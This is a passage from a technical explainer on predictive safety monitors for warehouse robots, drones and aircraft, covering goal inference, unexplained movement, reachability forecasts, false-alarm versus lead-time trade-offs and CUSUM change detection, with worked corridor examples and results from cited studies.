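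The forecast rule keeps V this low only because the bay is not on the list of intents. Suppose the monitor instead starts with equal belief in the dock, the charger trip and the bay. After the robot moves to cell 5, which fits the charger trip and the bay equally well, belief in the bay is 0.47 and V is 0.32, which may be enough for a false alarm. When the robot turns back to cell 4, V falls to zero because the bay is out of range.

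The opposite case can arise when two routes lead to the right destination. Suppose a robot ordered to go to the dock reaches a fork. The dock is six moves away through an aisle that is closed because people are working in it, and ten moves away by the open route. At β = 1, a robot that ignores the closure takes the aisle with probability 0.98. If the monitor assigns probability 1 to the dock being the robot's destination but only 0.5 to the robot respecting the closure, the probability that the robot enters the aisle on its next move is 0.49. A goal rule that compares destinations raises no alarm, because the dock is the right destination. Comparing whole formulas would help only if the monitor could distinguish "reach the dock" from "reach the dock and avoid the aisle". It can't do this from the robot's movement before the fork, because both formulas favour the same moves up to that point.

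A forecast that assumes fixed intents levels off, as its horizon grows, at the belief that the bay is the robot's goal. An alarm on goals that break the specification is therefore equivalent to a forecast with a very long horizon. It can warn of a forbidden destination several minutes away, but the robot's plans then have more time to change before it arrives. The broader goal rule, which reports any departure from the assigned trip, suits a declared intent such as a filed flight volume, where the supervisor wants to know about the departure itself.

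A monitor can use both rules if it sends a different message for each. "Probably heading for the charger instead of the dock" is a reason to check the robot's orders, while "49% chance of entering the closed aisle on the next move" may be a reason to stop the robot. Each message needs its own threshold, because a false alarm is much less disruptive when it leads to a quick check than to an emergency stop.

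## Unknown goals and movement that fits no goal

The calculations so far assume that the robot is pursuing a goal on the monitor's list, that it moves fairly efficiently, and that the map of the floor is correct. If any of these assumptions is false, Bayes' rule still returns probabilities that add up to 1, and the monitor cannot detect the error from those probabilities alone.

### How correct arithmetic gives a wrong goal

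Suppose the corridor robot drives from cell 4 to cell 6. A monitor whose only hypotheses are "dock" and "bay" assigns probability 0.98 to the bay, with β = 1 and no mixing. But the robot may not be going there:

- The true goal may be missing from the list. The robot is driving to a charger in cell 6.
- The map may be wrong. Boxes block the corridor at cell 2, and the robot is heading for an unmapped side door in cell 6 that leads round to the dock.
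- The goal may have changed. An operator sent the robot to the bay but has just redirected it to the dock.
- The robot may be damaged. It is trying to reach the dock, but a faulty position sensor has sent it the wrong way.

The robot's movement so far is the same in every case, so the monitor cannot yet distinguish the cases. Later movement may help, but only if it fits one of the monitor's hypotheses.

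Suppose the robot stops in cell 6, and the monitor treats standing still as a possible move with a cost of 1 per step. The probability of standing still is then 0.24 under either goal. Ten such steps in a row have a probability below one in a million under both goals, but Bayes' rule only compares the goals with each other, so belief in the bay stays at 0.98. With mixing at ε = 0.3, that belief falls to 0.51. The monitor then computes a 0.23 probability that the robot will enter the bay within two steps, although the robot may have stopped because its battery is flat.

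A robot that paces between cells 5 and 6 causes a different error. With mixing, the updated belief is soon 0.77 for the bay after each step right and 0.77 for the dock after each step left. Before every move, the monitor gives a probability of 0.64 to the direction the robot does not take.

A poor starting belief can also delay the monitor in identifying the right goal. If the monitor starts with a probability of 0.01 for the bay, three moves toward it raise the belief to only 0.80. The belief passes 0.9 on the fourth move, which takes the robot into the bay. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute in advance how long a predictor would need to recover from such a wrong belief. A designer could use this calculation to reject starting beliefs that make the monitor too slow.

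### A hypothesis for unexplained movement

The simplest remedy is a default hypothesis that permits any behaviour. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan added one to their 2023 monitor so that its hypotheses covered every possible sequence of regions. Without it, a robot's movement could rule out every mission on the list, and every hypothesis would then have zero probability, leaving the monitor nothing to rescale.

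Their default applies to missions, so its probability changes only when the robot reaches a labelled region. A robot that breaks down or paces between regions without entering one never triggers an update. To detect this, the monitor also needs a default for single moves, such as one that makes every available move equally likely (the noisy-rationality formula with β = 0).

If the robot in the corridor cannot stand still, this default gives each direction a probability of 0.5. A step right followed by a step left has a probability of 0.25 under the default and 0.105 under either goal. If the three hypotheses start with equal belief and the monitor does not mix, belief in the default reaches 0.87 after six moves of pacing and 0.94 after eight.

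Mixing at ε = 0.3 erases this evidence almost as fast as it accumulates, so belief in the default levels off at 0.58, compared with 0.92 at ε = 0.05. A monitor that needs to notice new goals quickly could therefore run a separate calculation with a longer memory to detect unexplained movement.

The default also accounts for trips to unlisted goals if they lead away from the listed ones. In an open hall with the dock due west and the bay due east, the monitor's belief in the default rises from one third to 0.96 after the robot drives north for three moves. In the corridor, however, a trip to an unlisted charger in cell 6 looks like the start of a trip to the bay, so the default only reduces the monitor's confidence. After two moves to the right, belief in the bay is 0.75 instead of 0.98.

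Stopping should have its own hypothesis. If the default treats standing still as one of three equally likely moves and starts with belief 0.05, the robot has to stand still for 17 steps before belief in the default passes 0.9. Belief in a hypothesis that the robot has stopped, with a probability of 0.9 for standing still at each step, passes 0.9 in four steps.

The monitor should treat "unexplained" as a warning in itself, because a high belief in the default can lower the violation probability when the monitor has the least information about the robot. The default forecast is a random walk, which typically ends about 5 cells from its start after 25 moves. A robot driving steadily to an unlisted goal covers 25 cells in that time, so the forecast may miss a forbidden region directly in the robot's path.

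The two warnings also call for different responses. "Heading for the bay" is a reason to redirect or stop the robot, while "movement unexplained" is a reason to check its condition, its orders and the map, and to stop relying on goal-based forecasts in the meantime.

### Inferring β during operation

With a single default, a monitor treats movement as either goal-directed or random. A monitor can represent intermediate cases by treating β as unknown. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) did this for a small drone flying around a walking person in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They interpreted β as model confidence, meaning how well the model explains the person's current movement. A sensible person can have a low β if the model lacks something that affects their path.

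The method repeats these steps:

1. The drone keeps a belief over about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. When the person moves, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule.
3. It shifts all the beliefs slightly toward equality, so that older observations count less.
4. It forecasts the person's position under each β and averages the forecasts by belief.
5. It rejects any point on its planned path where the forecast chance of a collision exceeds 1%.

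Suppose a person is walking to a known goal and steps around a coffee spill that is not on the drone's map. The sideways steps are unlikely under a high β, so the drone's belief shifts toward lower values of β and its forecast widens. When the person heads straight for the goal again, the belief gradually returns to high values and the forecast narrows.

Trust in the model falls faster than it recovers. For example, suppose a monitor knows that a corridor robot's goal is the dock, and considers only β = 2 and β = 0.1, with equal belief in each at the start. Three moves toward the dock raise its belief in β = 2 to 0.85, and one move away cuts it to 0.19. It then takes six moves toward the dock to bring the belief back above 0.85.

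Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of β = 0.05 and β = 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods were similarly safe and efficient. With the spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while with either fixed value the drone came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal missing from the list, the drone's closest distance to them was similar with all three methods, but the adaptive drone finished several seconds faster.

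Even the very cautious β = 0.05 brought the drone closer to people avoiding the spill, possibly because a very wide forecast puts so little probability on any one place that the place passes the 1% test. The drone also checked each future moment separately, which understates the risk over a whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

A low β does not make a forecast safer in every respect. The table gives the forecast probability that a robot in cell 6 enters the bay within four steps, if the monitor assigns probability 1 to the robot's goal.

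| β | Robot going to the dock | Robot going to the bay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A monitor using β = 0 raises an alarm for every robot in cell 6 if the alarm threshold is 0.3, including those on their way to the dock. If the threshold is 0.5, it raises none, even for a robot driving straight to the bay. On a map with many forbidden regions, a wide forecast touches more of them, and each one adds to the risk of a false alarm. Fisac and colleagues describe the same problem as a trade-off between safety and the robot's ability to get anywhere. Too much caution makes their drone take detours or wait, whereas it gives a supervisor more alarms to check.

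Inferring β does not help when a robot follows a habit, because the monitor widens its forecast even though the robot's route is entirely predictable. The learned models of Elhadad and colleagues are better suited to habits.

### Inferring β and the goal together

When both β and the goal are unknown, the monitor needs a belief for every combination of the two, since a move that looks wasteful for one goal may be efficient for another. Yin and colleagues keep a separate distribution over β for each candidate goal. Their program ran at about 547 updates per second, and they demonstrated it on a flying robot and a four-legged one. Their method assumes that β stays constant over the observed path, whereas the 2018 method moves its beliefs toward equality, which allows for a sudden change such as a wheel fault.

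In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2025) moved this kind of forecast to a graphics processor (GPU), which can run thousands of small calculations at once. Their program simulates 8,192 possible futures, called particles. For each particle, it draws a goal and a β from the current joint belief and keeps both fixed up to the horizon.

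They timed a ten-step forecast for one person, with ten goals, five values of β and 96 possible moves per step:

| Hardware and software | Time per forecast |
|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, plain Python | 2.493 seconds |
| Ordinary processor, compiled code | 0.229 seconds |
| GPU, uncompiled code | 3.253 seconds |
| GPU, compiled code | 0.008 seconds |

The compiled GPU program therefore produces about 125 forecasts per second. Lu and colleagues report that it is 300 times as fast as plain Python. It is about 29 times as fast as compiled code on an ordinary processor, and this comparison is a fairer measure of what the GPU contributes.

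They also tested the method on a wheeled robot among people walking to changing goals in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five people and 21 possible goals, the program made 11 forecasts per second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people, eight goals and a different planner, it made 45 forecasts per second and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second. The camera tracked people only 30 times per second, so in the second test the program made forecasts more often than it received new tracking data.

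At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues therefore ruled out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as stationary. This frees up space but could make the forecast too narrow when someone suddenly starts moving.

They also observed near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. Some forecasts passed through obstacles, and people often changed their movements in response to the robot. Faster computation reduces the delay before a forecast, but it cannot correct these errors. The tests did not compare fast and slow forecasts under otherwise equal conditions, so they do not show how much the speed improved safety.

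The speed may be more useful for monitoring many robots. At 0.008 seconds per forecast, one GPU could in principle forecast for 125 robots once per second, if each robot had a similar number of goals.

### Checking the model against observations

None of these methods directly tests how good the monitor's forecasts are. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second monitor to do this. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the system it describes. At each step, the second monitor uses the model to predict the next state, then scores the prediction against what happens. It reports an interval for the average expected score so far. With a chosen high probability, the interval contains that average at every step of the run, so an operator can check it at any time.

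One of their scores is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each state's forecast probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the state occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the model assumes that the corridor robot is going to the dock with β = 1, a move toward the dock scores 0.03 and a move away scores 1.55. The average score is 0.21 if the model is correct.

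Henzinger and colleagues also compare the model with a simpler one, such as uniform random movement, because the score is easier to interpret next to a reference. The random model always scores 0.5 in the corridor. If the robot moves at random, the original model averages 0.79, and the comparison eventually shows that it is worse than guessing.

With their formula and an error probability of 5%, the monitor would need about 400 moves to reach that conclusion, while a trip from cell 4 to the bay takes four. In their experiments on eight standard Markov chains, a few comparisons were still undecided after 1,000 steps. The others took between 29 and 562 observations on average, and those with badly wrong models, whose probabilities they had inverted, took no more than 78. Each update took roughly 0.2 to 0.26 milliseconds, so the delay comes from gathering evidence.

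Alignment monitoring is therefore a good way to detect an outdated map or a β that is too high over a week of trips, but it is poorly suited to warning of a single bad trip. The method allows predictions to depend on the whole history, so an operator could apply it directly to a goal-inferring monitor's forecasts.

An average can also hide the most important errors. A model may predict movement well throughout a warehouse but badly at the one junction that leads to the bay. Henzinger and colleagues propose a weighted score for such cases. In one example, their model puts a system's probability of staying safe at 0.9, but the true probability is zero because the model omits a transition. A score that gave more weight to transitions out of the supposedly safe states exposed the error sooner than the ordinary average did. In the warehouse, the operator could give more weight to moves near forbidden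 regions.

### Laying out the workspace to separate goals early

An operator who controls the building can make a robot's goal easier to infer by changing the layout, which is called goal recognition design. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, credit Keren, Gal and Karpas with formulating the problem in 2014. Its standard measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. For two goals, *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it as the length of the longest initial sequence of moves that a plan for one goal can share with a plan for the other.

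In the corridor, the worst-case distinctiveness is zero, because the first move is efficient for only one goal. Suppose instead that the routes to the dock and the bay share a lane for 12 cells and then fork, with the bay two moves beyond the fork. The worst-case distinctiveness is then 12. The robot's movement fits both goals until it leaves the fork, when it is one move from the bay. If the operator puts up a barrier that sends traffic for the bay down a separate lane from the start, the number falls to zero and the monitor has the whole trip to give a warning.

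For safety monitoring, it makes sense to apply the measure only to pairs of goals in which one is forbidden, because telling two harmless destinations apart may improve the forecast but does little to improve the warning.

Finding the best changes can be slow because each possible layout requires new route calculations. Kasumba and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a layout's worst-case distinctiveness and used it to choose which cells to block or unblock. On 13-by-13 grids, exhaustive search took more than an hour for a single layout. Their method avoided this search and reduced ambiguity more than step-by-step alternatives did.

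They also tested the idea on people, who often do not take the shortest path. In navigation games on a 6-by-6 grid, a model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71% of players' moves in the test data, and a model trained on other players' moves predicted 84%. They then asked 200 people to navigate original or redesigned layouts. Those designed with the learned model had the least overlap between routes to different goals and made it easiest to infer a player's goal from the first part of the route. But each redesign could use up to 20 changes, which is more than half the number of cells if these grids were also 6-by-6, and few warehouses could be changed that much.

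Smaller changes can also help. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes how to arrange a shared workspace so that the person's chosen goal stands out from the others that are valid at that point in the task. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot chooses its own actions to make the person's next move as informative as possible about their goal, without changing the workspace. A supervisor who can contact the monitored robot can more easily ask for its current destination and compare the answer with its movement.

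### Falling back on what is physically reachable

The monitor cannot infer a robot's goal from path costs if the robot's movements do not reveal it. In that case, or when the robot's movement remains unexplained, the monitor can instead forecast every place the robot could physically reach within the horizon. This forecast requires no list of goals and no β, but it still depends on a correct map and a correct limit on the robot's speed.

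However, this forecast raises many alarms. With a horizon of two steps, it raises one for every robot in cell 6, whichever way the robot is going. Bansal and colleagues consider such forecasts too conservative for routine use around people and propose an intermediate method. It discards moves whose probability under the current belief falls below a threshold and treats all the others as equally possible. The forecast then depends less on exact probabilities, which are likely to be wrong when the model is wrong. In one of their examples, a person walks straight between the only two goals in the model. The intermediate forecast was more robust to this modelling error than an ordinary probabilistic forecast and narrower than the full set of reachable positions.

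The moves that a threshold discards still depend on the model. Suppose the monitor assigns probability 0.98 to the dock, with β = 1. The chance that the robot moves right is then 0.13, so a threshold of 0.2 removes that move and a threshold of 0.1 keeps it. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) adjusts the forecast as confidence in the model changes. It computes the reachable positions in advance as a function of the confidence parameter, so the system can switch to a wider set during operation without repeating the full calculation. A monitor could similarly forecast from goals while they explain the robot's movement, and widen the forecast toward everything reachable when they no longer do.

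## False alarms, missed violations and how early the warning comes

The alarm threshold and horizon that the designer chooses determine how many false alarms the monitor raises, how many violations it misses and how early it warns.

Suppose the corridor robot drives from cell 4 straight to the bay in cell 8. The table shows the violation probability V in each cell for three horizons. The calculations use the carried-over beliefs from the earlier example (β = 1, ε = 0.3) and a fixed intent for each simulated path.

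| The robot is in | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| cell 5 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| cell 6 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| cell 7 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and a horizon of two steps, the alarm sounds in cell 6. Extending the horizon to four steps makes it sound earlier, in cell 5. With a threshold of 0.4 and a horizon of six steps, it sounds in cell 4 before the robot has moved, so every robot that starts there sets it off. With a threshold of 0.8 and a horizon of two steps, it never sounds, so the monitor misses every violation.

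Raising the alarm earlier flags more robots that would not have broken their specification. At β = 1, a robot bound for the dock takes 12% of its steps in the wrong direction, so a few of these robots move toward the bay before turning back.

| Threshold and horizon | Alarm sounds on reaching | Lead time | Dock-bound robots that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, four steps | cell 5 | at least 3 moves | 14% |
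| 0.5, two steps | cell 6 | at least 2 moves | 1.8% |
| 0.7, two steps | cell 7 | at least 1 move | 0.25% |

Each extra move of lead time multiplies the false alarms by about seven. But if stopping the robot takes two moves, an alarm in cell 7 may come too late, and an evaluation should count the violation as missed.

### What counts as a false alarm

An alarm is false if no violation would have followed, but once a supervisor stops the robot, nobody can observe whether one would have. Air traffic recordings have the same problem, because controllers have already steered the aircraft apart. *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information* (Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee, 2004) got around this by shifting recorded flights in time until their paths conflicted, which produced 546 losses of separation for testing a warning program.

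An alarm can be correct when it sounds but later prove unnecessary. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, distinguishes alerts caused by sensor errors from alerts about hazards that later stop being a threat. If an operator redirects a robot just after an alarm, the alarm is of the second kind, and better sensors would not have prevented it.

Published false alarm rates also have different denominators. Bilimoria and colleagues divide the number of false alerts by the number of all alerts. Other studies divide it by the number of safe cases, time steps or hours of operation. The same monitor can therefore have a rate of 2% by one measure and 95% by another.

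### A drone monitor that uses motion alone

Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2020), in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis*, tested a monitor that has no list of goals. It infers how the drone is turning and works out where that could take it:

1. Every 0.4 seconds, it receives the drone's position and velocity.
2. It updates a belief over a grid of possible turn rates, using Bayes' rule and the same kind of mixing as the 2021 intent monitor.
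3. For each turn rate, it looks up a set that contains every position the drone could occupy at the end of the horizon.
4. It adds up the probabilities of all turn rates whose set touches the obstacle.
5. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 0.95.

The sets allow for measurement errors and for changes in speed and turn rate during the forecast. Computing one takes between 1 and 14 seconds, which is too slow in flight. But the drone moves the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so the program can compute a set once, then shift and rotate it to match the current position and heading. Chou and colleagues computed 5,600 sets for each horizon in advance, finishing them all within four hours on 25 processor cores.

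The monitor was tested on recordings from a 2017 flight of a Talon drone over grassland in Colorado. The test used 100 straight segments and 100 turns, picked at random and each about 14 seconds long, with an imaginary obstacle of 5 by 5 metres placed either on the drone's path or between 10 and 200 metres to the side. The monitor received eight seconds of flight data before each forecast.

The monitor detected every collision at every horizon. The table gives the share of safe cases in which it raised a false alarm, first for straight segments and then for turns.

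| Obstacle's distance from the path | 2 seconds ahead | 4 seconds ahead | 6 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0%, 0% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| 20 m | 0%, 0% | 34%, 58% | 100%, 100% |
| 50 m | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 99% |
| 70 m | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
| 100 m | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 20% |
| 200 m | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Chou and colleagues also tried a sampling method, which simulates 100 flights for each turn rate and counts that turn rate's probability if any of the flights hits the obstacle. Its only false alarms were for obstacles 10 metres from straight paths at 6 seconds, where the rate was 2%. But it missed most of the collisions:

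| Horizon | Missed on straight segments | Missed on turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 31% | 58% |
| 4 seconds | 90% | 89% |
| 6 seconds | 97% | 95% |

Zero misses in 200 independent cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%. These cases give weaker evidence because they are not independent. The paper reports 800 seconds of usable flight, so 200 segments of 14 seconds must overlap heavily. (In his talk, Sankaranarayanan says the dataset covers 45 minutes, which would leave less overlap.)

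### Why one method raises false alarms and the other misses collisions

The reachable sets are deliberately too large. If the set for one turn rate overlaps a corner of the obstacle, the monitor counts that turn rate's full probability, although most flights at that rate would miss. The total is therefore an upper limit on the collision probability. In a small example in the paper, this limit was 0.086, while sampling gave 0.047. A total of 0.95 means that nearly all plausible turn rates could lead to a collision, which is a much weaker claim than a 95% chance of collision.

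The sets also grow quickly with the horizon. The model lets the turn rate change by up to 0.045 radians per second at each step, and these changes can all be in the same direction. A drone flying straight could therefore turn by 10 degrees in 2 seconds, 46 degrees in 4 and 108 degrees in 6. At 15 metres per second, it would move about 2, 15 and 42 metres to the side, and the permitted changes in speed could add as much as 13 metres at 6 seconds. These distances roughly match those at which the false alarms stop in the table.

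A higher threshold would not remove most of these false alarms. If every plausible set touches the obstacle, the total is 1 and the alarm sounds at any threshold. The designer has to shorten the horizon or put tighter limits on how the drone turns instead. Gaydos (2013) similarly found that parameter changes alone could not reduce the false alerts from an air traffic control conflict detector to an acceptable level.

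Sampling can instead miss violations because 100 simulated flights leave gaps. Suppose that for each turn rate, the drone's possible positions are spread evenly over a square 40 metres on a side. The obstacle covers 1/64 of that square, so there is about a 79% chance that at least one of the 100 flights hits it. The method then counts about 79% of the total probability, which is below the 0.95 needed for an alarm, so none sounds even if the drone is going to collide. With 1,000 flights, nearly every turn rate would count and the alarm would sound. But it would also sound for obstacles in parts of the square that the drone never visits, so the method would start to raise the same false alarms as the sets.

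The threshold of 0.95 therefore affects the two methods very differently, and Chou and colleagues report results only for that value. A lower threshold would have made sampling miss fewer collisions but raise some more false alarms. To find out which method better distinguishes collisions from safe flights, one would have to vary the threshold for both and compare their false alarms at the same rate of missed collisions.

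### A longer horizon and a better forecast

The effect of the horizon also appears with a much simpler forecast. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) fit a polynomial curve to a vehicle's last few positions and extend it into the future. They tested this on a simulated racing car, where the monitor was supposed to warn whenever the car was about to come within 0.5 metres of the track's edge. Some controllers followed a planned path, and others steered toward the most open space.

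| Controller and horizon | Steps with a false warning | Warnings that were false | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path, 0.5 s | 1.25% | 12% | 0.50 s |
| Planned path, 1.0 s | 9.02% | 49% | 0.97 s |
| Open space, 0.5 s | 4.69% | 27% | 0.47 s |
| Open space, 1.0 s | 22.88% | 64% | 0.98 s |

Doubling the horizon doubled the lead time but produced five to seven times as many false warnings. The monitor missed fewer than 1% of the dangerous steps in all four cases.

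A better forecast can reduce both kinds of error at once. For the planned-path controllers at 1.0 seconds, the constant-velocity forecast gave false warnings at 21.39% of steps and missed dangers at 1.21%. The polynomial forecast reduced these figures to 9.02% and 0.08%. It was less successful with the jerkier open-space controllers. At 0.5 seconds, it missed far fewer dangers than the constant-velocity forecast but raised three times as many false warnings.

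### What knowing the goal could add

If the drone is flying to a landing site straight ahead, a hard turn toward an obstacle 50 metres to the side is physically possible but would serve no purpose. A monitor that takes the destination into account can give that turn a low probability and issue no warning. If the efficient route instead bends toward the obstacle, the monitor can predict the turn before it begins.

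Some of the best evidence for this comes from aviation. Bilimoria and colleagues tested a program that predicted each aircraft's path by extending its current velocity, using nearly eight hours of traffic with over 2,500 flights. The rates of missed and false alerts were both substantial, even less than five minutes ahead. Many of these errors involved an aircraft that had clearance to change its route or altitude, which the program could not take into account. When the researchers excluded those cases, both error rates at short range fell significantly.

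Missing flight plans caused a smaller share of the errors in longer forecasts, because small errors in measured velocity grow into large errors in position. This doesn't show that intent matters less at long range, because the program always projected straight lines and the study did not test forecasts that followed the flight plan.

Tang, Robinson and Denery's *Tactical Conflict Detection in Terminal Airspace* (2010) compared a route-based algorithm with an imitation of the existing straight-line system, using traffic near Dallas/Fort Worth and 70 recorded controller errors. The algorithm assumes that an aircraft within half a nautical mile of its expected route will follow it, and that one further away will fly straight until it meets the route again. It raised two false alerts per hour and gave an average lead time of 38 seconds. This was significantly fewer false alerts than the straight-line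 system raised, with little loss of lead time. The algorithm took its routes from filed plans and standard approaches, so the result shows the value of knowing the intended route. A monitor that has to infer the goal from movement would gain less.

No published test seems to compare the 2020 motion monitor and the 2021 intent monitor on the same recordings. Such a test should include vehicles whose goals are missing from the hypothesis set, because goal inference could lead to more missed violations in those cases. Jilkov and Li, who compare aircraft alerts with and without intent information, describe a suitable way to set the thresholds. They choose each threshold to detect as many conflicts as possible within a limit on operational cost, which rises with the false alarm rate.

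The two methods could also work together. If no reachable set touches a forbidden region, the monitor doesn't need to raise an alarm, whatever the robot's goal. Otherwise, it can use the inferred goal to decide whether to raise one. In the drone experiment, the reachability check would have sent every collision on to goal inference and dismissed all the safe cases at 2 seconds. At 6 seconds, nearly every case with an obstacle within 50 metres would have needed goal inference.

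### Rare violations make most alarms false

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 mission in 1,000 heads for a forbidden region. The monitor detects 95% of these missions and raises an alarm on 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 missions, there are on average:

- 0.95 real alarms (1 × 0.95);
- 19.98 false alarms (999 × 0.02).

About 1 alarm in 22 is therefore correct. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) similarly argues that because collisions are rare, only a small proportion of alarms in cars are followed by a collision, even when the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

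Better detection hardly helps here. Even if the monitor caught every bad mission, only 1 alarm in 21 would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real. A monitor with good detection needs a false alarm rate roughly no higher than the share of bad missions for at least half of its alarms to be real.

The same monitor would do very well at an airfield where 1 drone in 10 is an intruder, raising 95 real alarms and 18 false ones in 1,000 flights. A test with many violations can therefore make a monitor look much better than it will be in routine use. In the racing experiment, with the open-space controllers and a horizon of 0.5 seconds, 27% of the warnings were false even though about one step in eight preceded an unsafe state.

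A false alarm rate of 2% per mission is also hard to achieve because the monitor makes a new forecast at every step. If a mission has 200 steps and the errors are independent, the rate per step has to be about 0.01%. In practice, the rate per step can be somewhat higher because errors cluster, as when one detour pushes V above the threshold for several steps in a row. An operator needs to know the rate per mission or per hour, and an evaluation should count consecutive warnings as one alarm.

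A second check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. For example, the monitor could request the robot's current destination and cancel the alarm if that destination is harmless. If this check cancels 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, about 1 in 3 of the remaining alarms is real. This only works well if the two checks' errors are fairly independent. A robot that is in the wrong place because of a faulty position sensor may still report the right destination, and the check would cancel a real alarm.

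### How much evidence to wait for

Another way to reduce false alarms is to gather more evidence before raising an alarm, but this also delays the real ones. The statistical theory of this trade-off is called quickest change detection. It assumes that observations follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. The aim is to find the rule that detects the change fastest at a given rate of false alarms.

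The standard rule is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, write it as

Wₙ = max(Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ), 0), with W₀ = 0

Here ℓ(Xₙ) is the logarithm of the ratio of the new observation's probability after the change to its probability before the change. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b.

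Suppose β = 1 and a robot is heading to the dock when a faulty order sends it to the bay. A step toward the bay has a probability of 0.88 after the change and 0.12 before it, so it adds log(0.88/0.12) = 2 to W. A step toward the dock subtracts 2, but W never falls below zero, so a long trip toward the dock before the faulty order doesn't delay the alarm. Under Bayes' rule without mixing, evidence that the robot is obeying its orders builds up during that trip and delays the alarm.

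The table gives exact averages for a corridor so long that its ends do not affect them. The delay is for a robot whose W is zero when its goal changes.

| Threshold b | Average moves between false alarms | Average delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.1 moves |
| 4 | 79 | 2.4 moves |
| 6 | 607 | 3.7 moves |
| 8 | 4,520 | 5.0 moves |

For every 1.3 moves of extra delay, false alarms become about seven times rarer. Xie and colleagues give the general relation for low false alarm rates:

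average delay ≈ |log α| / D

In this formula, α is the number of false alarms per observation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount each observation adds to the evidence after the change. For the corridor robot, D = 2 × (0.88 − 0.12) ≈ 1.52, and the formula gives 5.5 moves for the last row of the table. At β = 0.5, the robot wanders more and D falls to 0.46, so the delay would be about three times as long for the same false alarm rate.

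*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. The worst case is taken over all times at which the change could happen. Xie and colleagues add that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal at every false alarm rate. These results require independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. Under these conditions, no other rule avoids the trade-off between delay and false alarms, so the only way to shorten the delay at the same false alarm rate is to make each observation more informative.

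Reading the robot's position more often does not necessarily make the warning come earlier. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its standard deviation, and CUSUM detects the change after 60 samples, which takes two months at one sample a day and one second at 60 samples a second. But the samples in that example are independent, whereas ten position readings during a single move mostly repeat the same information, because a robot gives new evidence about its goal only when it makes a choice.

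The aviation systems use a simpler rule. Bilimoria and colleagues' program raised an alert only after predicting a conflict in three consecutive radar cycles. If noise caused a false prediction in 10% of cycles, independently each time, the chance of false predictions in any given three consecutive cycles would be 0.1%. But if the program recognised a real conflict in 90% of cycles, it would raise the alert by the third cycle only 73% of the time, and later otherwise. A cycle with no predicted conflict restarts the count, whereas CUSUM subtracts that observation's evidence and keeps the rest.

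CUSUM also requires a model of how the robot will move after the change. A monitor with several forbidden regions can run one calculation for each, but then their false alarms add up. The false alarm rates in the table depend on the assumed move probabilities. A robot that takes ten steps around a stack of pallets can set off the alarm at any of these thresholds, because its wrong steps all have one cause and do not cancel out. Conformal calibration, covered in the next section, sets the threshold from recorded runs instead of these probabilities.

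### Where the time goes

The delay between a robot setting off for the wrong place and stopping includes time for sensing, gathering evidence, computing, human response and braking. How long each takes varies widely between systems.

Sensing took 0.4 seconds per reading in the drone recordings. The radar updates every 4.8 seconds in Tang and colleagues' data and every 12 seconds in Bilimoria and colleagues'. Requiring several readings as evidence multiplies these intervals. Tang and colleagues' algorithm recognises certain turns only after three consecutive course changes in the same direction, which takes about 14 seconds of radar data. With 12-second updates, an alert that requires three consecutive predictions comes 24 seconds after the first prediction.

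The next table compares computing times per forecast, although the programs ran on different computers.

| Monitor | Time per forecast |
|---|---|
| Drone monitor (2020), reachable sets | 0.10 seconds at every horizon |
| Drone monitor (2020), sampling | 0.41 to 0.53 seconds |
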